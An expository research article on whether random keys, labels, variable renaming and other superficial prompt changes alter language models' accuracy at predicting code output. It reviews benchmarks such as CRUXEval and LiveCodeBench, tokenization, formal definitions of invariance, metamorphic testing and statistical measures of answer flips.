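# Do Prepended Keys, Labels and Other Superficial Prompt Changes Affect How Accurately Language Models Reason About Code?

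## Code-reasoning tests and changes that should not matter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can often work out what a short program will do without running it. Researchers call this code reasoning, as distinct from writing new code. They usually test it with output prediction, in which a model is given a program and an input and must state the exact result.

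Suppose a one-line Python function, `f(s, k)`, returns `s[k:] + s[:k]`, where `s[k:]` is the text `s` from position `k` onwards and `s[:k]` is the part before it. The function moves the first `k` characters to the end, so `f("abcde", 2)` gives `"cdeab"`. Adding a support-ticket number or a string of random characters above the code, or renaming the variables, doesn't change that result. A model that had really worked out the answer would presumably still give it after any of these changes.

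Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would put random hexadecimal strings (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) in front of an output-prediction benchmark and count the changed answers. Any claim about random keys and code therefore has to be inferred from one of two related lines of work. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) placed meaningless text before general questions of knowledge and reasoning, not code questions. The text consisted of pseudo-words, random lowercase strings of three to eight letters, and ran to 10,000 tokens (word fragments, roughly) by default, though the paper also tested lengths down to ten tokens. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used output prediction but altered the programs themselves, for instance by renaming variables or adding false comments.

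### CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench

Much of the work on output prediction builds on CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. To generate them, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) gave Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, the name of one of 69 built-in string, list and dictionary methods and asked for a function that used it, along with five test inputs. They ran the resulting 102,000 functions to get the true outputs, then removed any that used floating-point arithmetic, imports or randomness, had side effects, or were much longer than a few lines. The remaining functions were meant to be simple enough for a good programmer to work out mentally in about a minute.

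The filtering makes the benchmark well suited to testing the effect of stray text. Each function is deterministic, so each question has one right answer. If a model's answer for `f("abcde", 2)` changes, the change can't reflect a second defensible reading of the wording, as it might with a general-knowledge question.

CRUXEval also includes the reverse task, input prediction, in which the model sees the function and an output and must supply an input that produces it. Any such input is correct, so for `"cdeab"` the model could answer either `f("abcde", 2)` or `f("cdeab", 0)`. Gu and colleagues regard this task as the test of higher-level understanding of the code, since the model cannot simply follow the program from top to bottom.

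Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) tested output prediction on human-written code in *LiveCodeBench*. They started with about 2,000 correct solutions that users had submitted to LeetCode, a programming contest website, and removed long or computation-heavy ones. The execution part of the benchmark has 479 questions from 85 problems, with at most six per problem.

The two sets name their functions differently, which matters a good deal for renaming. CRUXEval's functions have the generic name `f`, while LeetCode functions have names like `findPrimePairs`, from which a reader can guess the kind of answer without reading the body. Replacing such a name with `f` removes that clue but leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is consistent with Lam and colleagues' finding that renaming was more damaging on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based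 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CRUXEval-X, an automatic translation of the tasks from Python into 19 other programming languages.

Both benchmarks score an answer by inserting it into an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if two values differ, and running that line, such as `assert f("abcde", 2) == "cdeab"`. The answer can use single or double quotation marks, but one misplaced letter makes it fail. Because models sample their words with some randomness, researchers ask each question several times and report pass@1, the average share of correct answers. A model that gives `"cdeab"` in seven tries out of ten scores 0.7 on that question.

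The scoring program must also find the answer in what the model writes. Gu and colleagues showed most models a solved example because, without one, many wrote replies that a program could not easily parse. So a change to the prompt can in principle lower a score by disrupting the reply's format without affecting the reasoning.

### Direct answers and written steps

A prompt can ask a model to answer directly or to write out its intermediate reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. LiveCodeBench's direct-answer prompt shows two solved examples and includes the instruction "Do NOT output any extra information". Its chain-of-thought prompt shows one example with numbered steps and asks the model to execute the program in the same way. For the rotation function, the steps might be that `s[2:]` is `"cde"`, `s[:2]` is `"ab"`, and joining them gives `"cdeab"`.

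A model that answers directly has to produce the `c` of `"cdeab"` without writing any intermediate results, while chain of thought lets it write out each step and use that text in the next one. When Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4 in October 2023, its score on output prediction rose from 63.4% to 81.9% when it wrote out its steps.

That was an average, and chain of thought could still hurt on single questions. One function replaced the string `77777` wherever it occurred, and the input was `7747777722`. GPT-4 got this right when answering directly, but with chain of thought it wrote that the five sevens were not there and got it wrong. An experiment on stray text therefore has to control whether the model reasons before answering, or it will mix the effect of the text with the effect of the reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning by default, and Zhang and colleagues switched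 this off in their main experiments wherever possible.

### One question, five altered prompts

A plain prompt for the rotation function could look like this:

```
Complete the assertion with the value that the function returns.

def f(s, k):
    return s[k:] + s[:k]

assert f("abcde", 2) ==
```

Each of the following variants makes one change to it.

| Variant | Changed text |
|---|---|
| Prepended key | `e07b4419fa3c82d6` on a line above the instruction |
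| Prepended label | `Ticket PAY-4821` on a line above the instruction |
| Renamed variables | `def f(qx7pd, m2vrk):` and `return qx7pd[m2vrk:] + qx7pd[:m2vrk]` |
| False comment | `# returns s in reverse order` above the return line |
| Reworded instruction | "What does this call give? Finish the last line." |

The correct completion is `"cdeab"` in all of them. The false comment is nonetheless an odd member of the group, because it makes a claim about the result. A model that answers `"edcba"` has followed the comment over the code, and that is a different failure from slipping because of a ticket number. The remaining changes add no evidence about the answer, which is the ordinary sense of a superficial change. (A formal definition of invariance has to say exactly what may vary and what must stay put.)

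Benchmark builders themselves reword prompts for different models. For output prediction on CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues used one prompt for most open models, another for OpenAI's, and a third for a model called Phind, which tended to start explaining before it completed the assertion. Any published score is measured under a particular wording, and Gu and colleagues warned that accuracy on CRUXEval "may be very sensitive to the prompt and task format".

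### How a key becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, and the model computes with these numbers rather than with letters. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The tokenizer splits the invented word into three tokens but keeps the ordinary words whole.

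This follows from how people build tokenizers. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that under byte-pair encoding, a common scheme, the tokenizer starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merge rules. The list comes from counting which pairs occur often in a large body of text. As a result, as Roberts, Han and Albanie note in *How Long is a Piece of String?* (2026), text full of common character sequences needs fewer tokens. A random key contains long common sequences only by chance.

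Hexadecimal text has a further handicap. Before any merging, many tokenizers split the text by a pattern, and no ordinary merge can cross a split. The pattern for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separates letters from digits and cuts digits into groups of at most three, according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026). Applied to the key in the table, it gives:

```
e  07  b  441  9  fa  3  c  82  d  6
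```

Those sixteen characters split into eleven pieces, so they take up at least eleven tokens. English prose of the same length would take up about four, by the rule of thumb of four characters per token. Roberts and colleagues think this rule is too crude, but it is good enough for this comparison. The label `Ticket PAY-4821` splits into five pieces, two of which are whole words.

The exact count depends on the model. An older OpenAI pattern puts no limit on a run of digits, as *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026) shows, so `4419` would stay whole in the first split. Still, measurements show that random-looking strings break into many tokens. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) replaced variable names in code-writing exercises with UUIDs, random identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits and four dashes, and counted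 about 20 tokens for each. *StringLLM* (2024) likewise reports that tokenizers break hashes, fixed-length fingerprints of data, into finer fragments than ordinary language.

Fragments like `07` or `fa` are common, but the full key almost certainly did not appear in a model's training data, because there are 16<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, possible keys of this length.

A key on its own line only moves the program's tokens further along in the prompt, while renaming changes the tokens themselves. The variables `s` and `k` occur six times between them, and renaming replaces each occurrence with a name like `qx7pd`, which the GPT-4o pattern splits into three pieces. The model has to track those pieces to follow the code. This is one reason to be careful about applying results on renaming to keys.

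### Where keys and labels come from

Strings like these get into prompts in many ways. Web services attach a request ID to each call so that engineers can trace it in the logs, and developers paste those logs into coding assistants. Git, the most widely used version-control system, identifies each saved version of code by a hexadecimal hash, and shortened hashes appear in ordinary documents. For example, a footnote in *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) links to a GitHub file whose address contains `4560a889`.

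Some people add random strings to prompts to prevent prompt caching. Model providers store the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt opens in exactly the same way, so a unique opening prevents reuse. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used prompts of random letters, for which the chance that two share even their first 15 tokens is below 10<sup>-25</sup>. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, put a UUID at the very start of an agent's standing instructions to get a baseline without caching. They note that timestamps and session identifiers break caches by accident in the same way. Their setup is very close to a prepended key, but they compared only cost and waiting time and did not measure whether the UUID changed the quality of the answers.

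Labels are often more stable. The agent system in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) keeps task identifiers in the fixed opening part of its prompts, because changing any byte there would prevent the stored computation from being reused. Benchmarks also number their tasks, and some include a canary string, a unique identifier that lets developers find the benchmark's files and remove them from training data.

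Task numbers and canaries are harder to classify as superficial changes because they may also be informative. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, a familiar task number, unlike a fresh random key, could help the model recall the answer.

Hexadecimal text also doesn't have to be random, because hexadecimal is only a notation. According to a draft filed with the IETF, an internet standards body, a UUID is a 128-bit value that one could equally write in binary or decimal. Hexadecimal can also encode a message. The sixteen-character string `6973206364656162` looks much like the key in the table, but under the standard numbering of letters it reads "is cdeab". Placed above the rotation function, it would give the answer to any model able to decode it. An experimenter who wants a meaningless key has to generate it at random, independently of the question.

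## What it means for an answer to be invariant

A model that works out the rotation function should answer `"cdeab"` to all five altered prompts. To put this generally, let x be a prompt, g a superficial change and M(x) the model's answer to x. The model is invariant to g if, for every prompt x,

M(g(x)) = M(x).

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this perfect semantic invariance. A single exception breaks it, so the paper instead measures how stable a model's outputs are.

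*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) allows equality between outputs to mean the same form, the same meaning, the same final answer or the same overall distribution. For output prediction, comparing final answers makes the most sense because the scoring program accepts both `'cdeab'` and `"cdeab"`.

Some answers should change with the prompt. If the question is which variable holds `"abcde"`, the answer is `s` before the renaming and `qx7pd` after it. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) calls this equivariance, meaning that changing the input changes the result in a matching way. Invariance is the special case in which the result stays the same. Renaming variables should leave a returned value unchanged, but it usually changes a chain of thought, which mentions the variables by name.

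### Models that sample their answers

With sampling, M(x) can differ between two runs of the same prompt. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time will be right once and wrong once in 42% of pairs of runs. For such models, invariance therefore means that p(g(x)) = p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model answers x correctly.

Zhang and colleagues use this kind of probability. They ask each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using ten random texts twice each, and compare the two averages. A question that one text made easier and another made harder could therefore appear unchanged. It would still not be strictly invariant, because the equation has to hold for each text separately.

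The wrong answers can also differ when p is equal. A model could be right 70% of the time in both cases but switch its usual mistake from `"edcba"` to `"abcde"`. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) requires the model's whole distribution of outputs to stay nearly the same under any change that preserves the logic of the prompt. Equal p is enough for questions about accuracy.

### Three strengths of invariance

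People who call a model robust may mean any of three things. The weakest is average invariance, which means that the model's mean accuracy over a benchmark stays the same. Per-question invariance requires p(g(x)) = p(x) for each question. It implies average invariance, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a key lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5 on one question and raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 on another, the average stays at 0.7 even though p changed on both questions.

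A model's average score can barely change, or even rise, while some of its correct answers become wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models that write checks for circuit designs. Giving the identifiers neutral names lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by only 1.0 percentage point, but the model got 10.2% of the behaviours it had previously got right wrong. The average for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose by 9.8 points, even though it lost 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right. The paper suggests that neutral names remove misleading hints in some cases and useful ones in others.

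Reasoning invariance is stronger still, because it requires the model to reach the same answer by the same steps, apart from the renamed variables. If the distribution of whole replies, including the steps, stays the same, then the probability of a correct answer does too. But a model can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, it might trace the two slices in the plain rotation function but misread the renamed one as always moving the last three characters to the front, which happens to produce `"cdeab"` for this input.

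Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, had experts read the models' explanations of their predictions on LiveCodeBench. The experts found flawed reasoning behind 55.1% of the correct predictions by Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model. The share was lower for stronger models, at 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, although the last two may have been trained on the benchmark.

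Reasoning invariance is also the hardest to test. A model that answers directly shows no steps to compare, and when a model does write out steps, they may not be what produced the answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite earlier work on question answering in which chains of thought often did not reflect what drove the prediction.

None of the three is the same as accuracy. A model that gave the answer `"cdeab"` and the same explanation for every question would satisfy all of them. Zhang and colleagues give a less extreme example. GPT-4.1 looks stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, but it gets only 3.8% right to begin with, so it has little room to get worse.

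### Hard cases

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) classifies changes to an input using a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right answer. A change is semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it doesn't. For code, an interpreter can serve as the oracle, and it shows that some changes that look harmless do change the correct answer.

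Take a short key placed inside the program. As a comment, it is inert:

```
# 7f3a9c
def f(s, k):
    return s[k:] + s[:k]
```

Without the `#`, most random keys would break the program. `7f3a9c` is a syntax error because a name can't start with a digit, so Python runs none of the code. `a3f9c2` is a legal name, but the program never defines it, so Python stops with an error before it reaches the function. A key that contains only digits, such as `402917`, is a valid number and has no effect. An experimenter who pasted random keys straight into the code would therefore change the right answer to most questions, then mark the model wrong for correctly predicting an error. Keys belong in a comment or, as in the earlier table, outside the program.

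Renaming variables can also break a program. If both variables of the rotation function became `k`, the first line would be `def f(k, k):`, which Python rejects. A new name can also shadow a built-in function by taking over its name. One of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's examples collects numbers in a set called `arr` and ends with `return sum(arr)`. They rename `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`. Renaming it to `sum` would give `return sum(sum)`, which would fail because `sum` would now refer to the set. They avoid this by choosing new names that don't clash with any existing ones, and they rerun the program's tests afterwards. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) check that the parsed program is identical apart from the names. They also exclude cases in which names can affect behaviour, such as when a program looks up a variable from a name stored as text.

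A change that passes the oracle test still isn't superficial if it adds evidence about the answer. For example, a benchmark's task number passes the test but may help a model that saw the benchmark in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. In one case, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task number `django__django-11451` and a fragment of the bug description, and the model produced the original fix exactly. Because the prompt contained both, it is unclear how much the number contributed.

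### What would guarantee invariance

We know without testing that Python's standard interpreter is invariant to comments and to consistent renaming of local variables, because it discards comments as it reads the source and stores a function's local variables in numbered slots. A variable in slot 0 stays in slot 0 whether it is named `s` or `qx7pd`.

Any system could get the same guarantee in the same way. Suppose a procedure c reduces every prompt to a standard form, with c(g(x)) = c(x), and the system answers from that form alone. Its answer is then M(x) = h(c(x)) for some function h, and

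M(g(x)) = h(c(g(x))) = h(c(x)) = M(x).

For comments and variable names, c could delete every comment and number the variables in order of appearance. The original and renamed rotation functions would both become:

```
def f(v0, v1):
    return v0[v1:] + v0[:v1]
```

The guarantee holds only if the model sees the standard form alone, because a model that also sees the original program can still react to the original names. It doesn't ensure that h is accurate, only that a wrong answer will be the same each time.

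Prepended keys are harder to handle. If every prompt follows a fixed template, c can remove everything before the instruction. In free text, c would have to identify which strings are irrelevant, and a string that looks random may be an input the program needs.

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) build the guarantee into the model. They modify the transformer, the design behind most current language models, so that it processes the input in parallel streams, one per interchangeable name. For the rotation function, one stream would mark each `s` as "this variable" and each `k` as "another variable", and the other would do the reverse. The streams share the same weights and exchange information by averaging, which doesn't depend on their order. Renaming the variables only reorders the streams. Işık and Li prove that the model's output for a renamed input is exactly its original output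 with the same renaming applied.

Their proof covers only tokens that the designer has declared interchangeable, so it does not guarantee that the answer stays the same when a key is placed above the question. They tested the design on copying and logic problems, not on Python programs. An ordinary transformer learns a separate representation for each token, and nothing in its design makes it treat `s` and `qx7pd` alike.

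### Why no standard form covers all equivalent programs

Two programs can look different but behave identically. For example, one might use a `for` loop where the other uses a `while` loop. No algorithm can convert every program into a standard form that is the same for two programs exactly when they behave the same on every input.

No algorithm c can give two programs the same output exactly when they behave the same. Suppose one could. Take any program P and an input for it. Let Q be a program that runs P on this input, discards the result and returns 0, and let Z be a program that returns 0 immediately. Q and Z behave the same if P stops, but differ if P runs forever, because then Q never returns. Comparing c(Q) with c(Z) would therefore show whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a more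 general result, Rice's theorem of 1953. They contrast it with consistent renaming, which an algorithm can usually check from the syntax alone.

Output prediction avoids this limit because it asks about one program and one input. Gu and colleagues had already run every CRUXEval function to get its output, so each is known to stop. Running the program gives the answer, and two programs that behave the same return the same value. A system that executes code correctly is therefore invariant to every meaning-preserving transformation, including rewritten loops, without having to decide whether two programs are equivalent. The returned value in effect serves as the standard form, so undecidability doesn't excuse a wrong answer when a variable is renamed.

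### Does understanding a program require invariance?

Researchers often take a failure of invariance to show that a model doesn't understand code. An early example is *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation* by Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023). They divided each code-writing exercise into three "blocks of influence" (the function's name, the task description and the worked examples) and altered these blocks, for instance by changing the name to `func` or removing the examples. They wrote that a model's reasoning "should remain invariant under changes that still provide enough context" or that would hardly trouble a human programmer. They presented this as a presumption and didn't argue for it at length.

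Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave more of a reason in the same year. Proper understanding of a programming language, they wrote, requires identifying its invariances, whereas a model that relies on shortcuts exploits correlations that may not hold elsewhere. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a program returns depends only on its meaning and its input.
2. A superficial change leaves both of these as they were.
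3. A system that understands the program works out its answer from the meaning and the input alone.
4. Therefore, the system gives the same answer before and after the change.

Premises 1 and 2 hold by definition, provided the experimenter has avoided the traps above. The conclusion follows by the standard-form argument, with the program's meaning and input in place of c(x). The argument's soundness therefore depends on premise 3, which is too strong as it stands. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska note that renaming variables also makes programs harder for people to understand. If a programmer loses track of `qx7pd` halfway through a function, it would be odd to conclude from that slip that she doesn't understand Python.

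Comparisons between models raise a similar difficulty. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which uses output prediction as a proxy for understanding, found that models were mostly robust to meaning-preserving transformations, with a few unexpected exceptions, notably among frontier models. If every such failure showed a lack of understanding, some of the most capable models would understand code less well than weaker ones, which seems unlikely.

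A pattern of failures is stronger evidence against reasoning than a single mistake. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson give the example of writing a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. They find it implausible that a model capable of true reasoning could do this for many pairs of positions but not for, say, 100 and 200. This claim is weaker than premise 3 and easier to accept, because it allows for occasional mistakes.

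A separate objection is that names can be useful evidence about what code does. Shen and colleagues point out that descriptive names help programmers find certain defects faster. Neither people nor models should be expected to ignore such names, since a reasoner with limited computation has good reason to use whatever evidence is available. Suppose that a model answering directly has worked out that a function rotates the string by two places, but not in which direction, so it gives even odds to `"cdeab"` and `"deabc"`. If the function is named `rotate_left`, and this name is four times as likely on a left rotation as on a right one, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of `"cdeab"` rises from 50% to 80%. Renaming the function `f` returns the probability to 50%, so the model isn't invariant even though it is using its evidence properly.

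However, names should have little influence once the model has worked out the answer from the code. If the model traces the slices and reaches odds of 999 to 1 in favour of `"cdeab"`, a misleading name of the same strength, such as `rotate_right`, only lowers the odds to about 250 to 1.

Shen and colleagues tested something close to this as a control in Face/Off, their study of renaming. They renamed only variables whose type (a number, say, or a list) was already clear from the surrounding code, 317 in all. The accuracy of three older models changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences from the original programs was statistically significant.

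In output prediction, the program and input always determine the answer, but a model may not have worked it out. Sensitivity to names can therefore be a sign of unfinished computation rather than a misunderstanding of the language. This might also excuse sensitivity to a familiar task number, but not to a random key, which is just as likely to appear above a left rotation as above a right one. A key should never change the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, however little the model has worked out.

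### Too much invariance

A model can also keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues called this excessive invariance, and showed that they could replace the visible content of almost any image without changing an image classifier's output. For the rotation function, swapping the two halves gives `return s[:k] + s[k:]`, which returns `"abcde"`. A model that still answers `"cdeab"` has probably recognised a familiar function and missed the edit.

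Miceli-Barone and colleagues found an extreme case in 2023. Python lets a program swap two built-in functions with a line like `len, print = print, len`, after which `print` measures length and `len` prints. They put lines like this above 1,000 real functions and tested whether models preferred a continuation that respected the swap or one that ignored it. Every text-completion model preferred the wrong continuation every time. Among the chat models, Anthropic's chose correctly in 10–18% of cases and OpenAI's in fewer than 4%.

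Later models did much better, though not uniformly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. With the rules written in one of the study's two notations, this swap cut o3-mini's accuracy on human-written programs from 100% to 41% and GPT-5-mini's from 99% to 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 97% on those programs, but it fell from 69% to 26% on much more complex machine-generated ones.

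Thimmaiah and colleagues also replaced the operators with characters from an ancient script, and o3-mini still scored 84% on the human-written programs. So it could follow unfamiliar rules fairly well, but had more trouble when a familiar symbol took on a new meaning. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) describes the same kind of error in logic problems. When a prompt defined AB to mean A + B, two of the three models still treated AB as ordinary Boolean multiplication.

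The same models can be too sensitive and too invariant. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, asked eight models to write tests for programs, then made small edits to the programs and asked again in a fresh session. After edits that changed a program's behaviour, 23,977 of the 119,163 new tests failed, and over 99% of the failing tests would have passed on the original program. In one example, the edit made a loop stop one step early, so the program counted nine strings, but GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected ten.

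Edits that preserved behaviour also lowered the pass rate, from 100% to 79%. That drop probably overstates the models' sensitivity. Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which every test passed the first time, so some failures were likely on a second attempt even without an edit. Some of the edits also added misleading names or comments, which are not strictly superficial.

A benchmark made up only of superficial changes can't detect excessive invariance, because a model that ignored the program would pass. It also needs small changes that do alter the answer, as in Honarvar and colleagues' sets of near-identical questions. Reducing over-sensitivity may even make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against over-sensitivity in image classifiers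 made them more likely to miss changes that mattered. Similarly, a language model trained to disregard variable names could conceivably also learn to overlook a swapped operator.

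## How a superficial change is tested

Software engineers use metamorphic testing to test programs whose output is hard to check. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, runs the program on both versions and compares the results. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points, a and c, in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But the shortest route from a to c must be as long as the shortest route from c to a, so if the program returns two different lengths, at least one of them is wrong.

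*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes such a rule as an implication: if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must also be related in a specified way. For a prepended key, the rule is that two prompts differing only in the key should get the same answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers that apply the method to models of code, usually by rewriting a program without changing its behaviour.

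Output prediction is an easier case than the network because running the program gives the correct answer, so the tester can check whether each answer is right as well as whether the two answers agree.

### From program to score

Lam and colleagues used a fairly typical procedure for CodeCrash. They first parsed each program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and then turned the tree back into text. This removed comments and standardised the layout, and the result served as the unaltered version. Without this step, a program with renamed identifiers would also differ from the original in its spacing, and it would be unclear which difference had affected accuracy.

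They then alter the tree. For example, in one LeetCode problem, `minimumCost(s='0011')` returns 2. Renaming turns the call into `f(Var_1='0011')`, because the question has to use the new names too. They run the altered program on the given input to confirm that it still works, give it to the model, and score the answer as the original benchmark does.

One run of the program is enough here, because the question concerns a single input. Larger programs need more checking. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, rewrote whole software projects. One of their 14 transformations changes `a + b` to `b + a`, which is safe for numbers but joins two strings in the wrong order, so they skip it wherever they can't establish the types. They applied each transformation wherever it could be used in three projects and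 ran about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. They call this evidence rather than proof, because tests don't cover every behaviour.

A prepended key needs none of these steps, because it doesn't change the program. Scoring can still go wrong. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* describes a scoring script that extracts the assertion from the model's reply and checks its value. Some models went on to write explanations or further examples after a correct answer, so the paper counts a reply as correct if any assertion in it is correct. This seems reasonable, but a reply that gave both `"edcba"` and `"cdeab"` would also pass if either was correct. A key that made a model more likely to give two answers could therefore raise the model's score without improving its reasoning.

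### Four measures of change

Let p again be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. For question i, let d<sub>i</sub> be the average p over the altered prompts minus p for the plain prompt. With N questions, Zhang and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy change = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>N</sub>) / N
- Instability (INS) = (|d<sub>1</sub>| + |d<sub>2</sub>| + … + |d<sub>N</sub>|) / N
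- Worst-tail degradation (WTD) = −(sum of the m lowest values of d<sub>i</sub>) / m, where m is K% of N, rounded up. They use K = 10.

In the earlier example, a key lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5 on one question and raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 on another. If the key has no effect on eight other questions, the accuracy change is zero, INS is 8 percentage points and WTD is 40 points.

The accuracy change misses gains and losses that cancel out across questions. INS detects these but doesn't show whether the key mostly helped or mostly hurt. INS also misses gains and losses that cancel out within a question, because d<sub>i</sub> is already an average over keys.

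WTD shows the harm, but the choice of K can hide how concentrated it is. Suppose 8 of 800 questions go from always right to always wrong. The worst 10% is 80 questions, so WTD is 8/80, or 10 points. If 80 questions each lost 10 points instead, WTD would still be 10 points, and INS would be 1 point either way. Only the individual values of d<sub>i</sub> distinguish the two cases.

The fourth measure, program-level strict robustness, is the share of programs for which the model is right on every variant:

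Strict robustness = (programs with all n variants answered correctly) / (all programs)

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* introduced this formula for ten altered inputs per program, each with its own correct output. It also works for ten keys placed before one question. *CoRE* (2026) applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to different implementations of the same task and also reports the share of implementations that the model gets right.

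Strict robustness depends on accuracy as well as invariance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero, even though keys never change its answer. The score also tends to fall as the number of variants grows. If a model ignores keys and has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get all ten variants right only 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of the time. A score of 60% is therefore evidence of sensitivity to keys only if the model scores higher on ten runs of the plain prompt.

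### Counting flips

Many studies compare one answer to the original question with one answer to the altered version instead of estimating p. Each question either keeps its result or flips. If a key turned 21 right answers wrong and 21 wrong answers right on CRUXEval's 800 questions, accuracy would be unchanged even though 42 questions had flipped.

Now suppose that there are 30 losses and 12 gains. Accuracy falls by 18/800, or 2.25 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, researchers often use McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

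χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 324/42 ≈ 7.7.

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one this large about 0.5% of the time. Two refinements are common. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which here gives 289/42, or 6.9. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses the exact binomial version, which amounts to calculating how often 42 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12. That would happen about 0.8% of the time, so the conclusion is the same.

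The formula uses only the questions that flip, so two equal changes in accuracy can provide very different amounts of evidence. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares two cases in which one model scores 99.7% and another 99.6% on 10,000 items. In the first, the models disagree on 12 items, split 11 to 1, so the statistic is 100/12, or 8.3. In the second, they disagree on 40 items, split 25 to 15, so the statistic is 100/40, or 2.5.

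McNemar's test compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so it doesn't measure how many answers flipped in total. The statistic is zero for 21 losses and 21 gains, and it would also be zero for 200 of each. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that a model is invariant. The test also assumes that questions are independent, which is doubtful for LiveCodeBench, where up to six questions come from the same problem.

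### The noise floor

A count of flips is hard to interpret because models also flip when the prompt stays the same. If the model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

A question that the model answers correctly half the time (p = 0.5) has a 0.5 chance of flipping between two identical runs, so 100 such questions will produce about 50 flips. In the example above, 84 such questions among the 800 would be enough to produce about 42 flips, even if the model's answers to the rest never changed. The flips would split roughly evenly between losses and gains, since each has probability p(1 − p). McNemar's test therefore remains a reasonable check on the change in accuracy, but the flips themselves may all be noise.

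The noise floor is the amount of apparent change that comes from repeated sampling alone. CodeCrash gives a rough idea of its size for output and input prediction. Lam and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature 0.2, which makes sampling only slightly random. In 95.78% of 241,944 combinations of model, question and version, the three answers were all right or all wrong. In the other 4.22%, one answer differed in correctness from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs disagreed. Overall, about 2.8% of pairs disagreed, which is equivalent to 22 to 23 flips per 800 questions without any change to the prompt.

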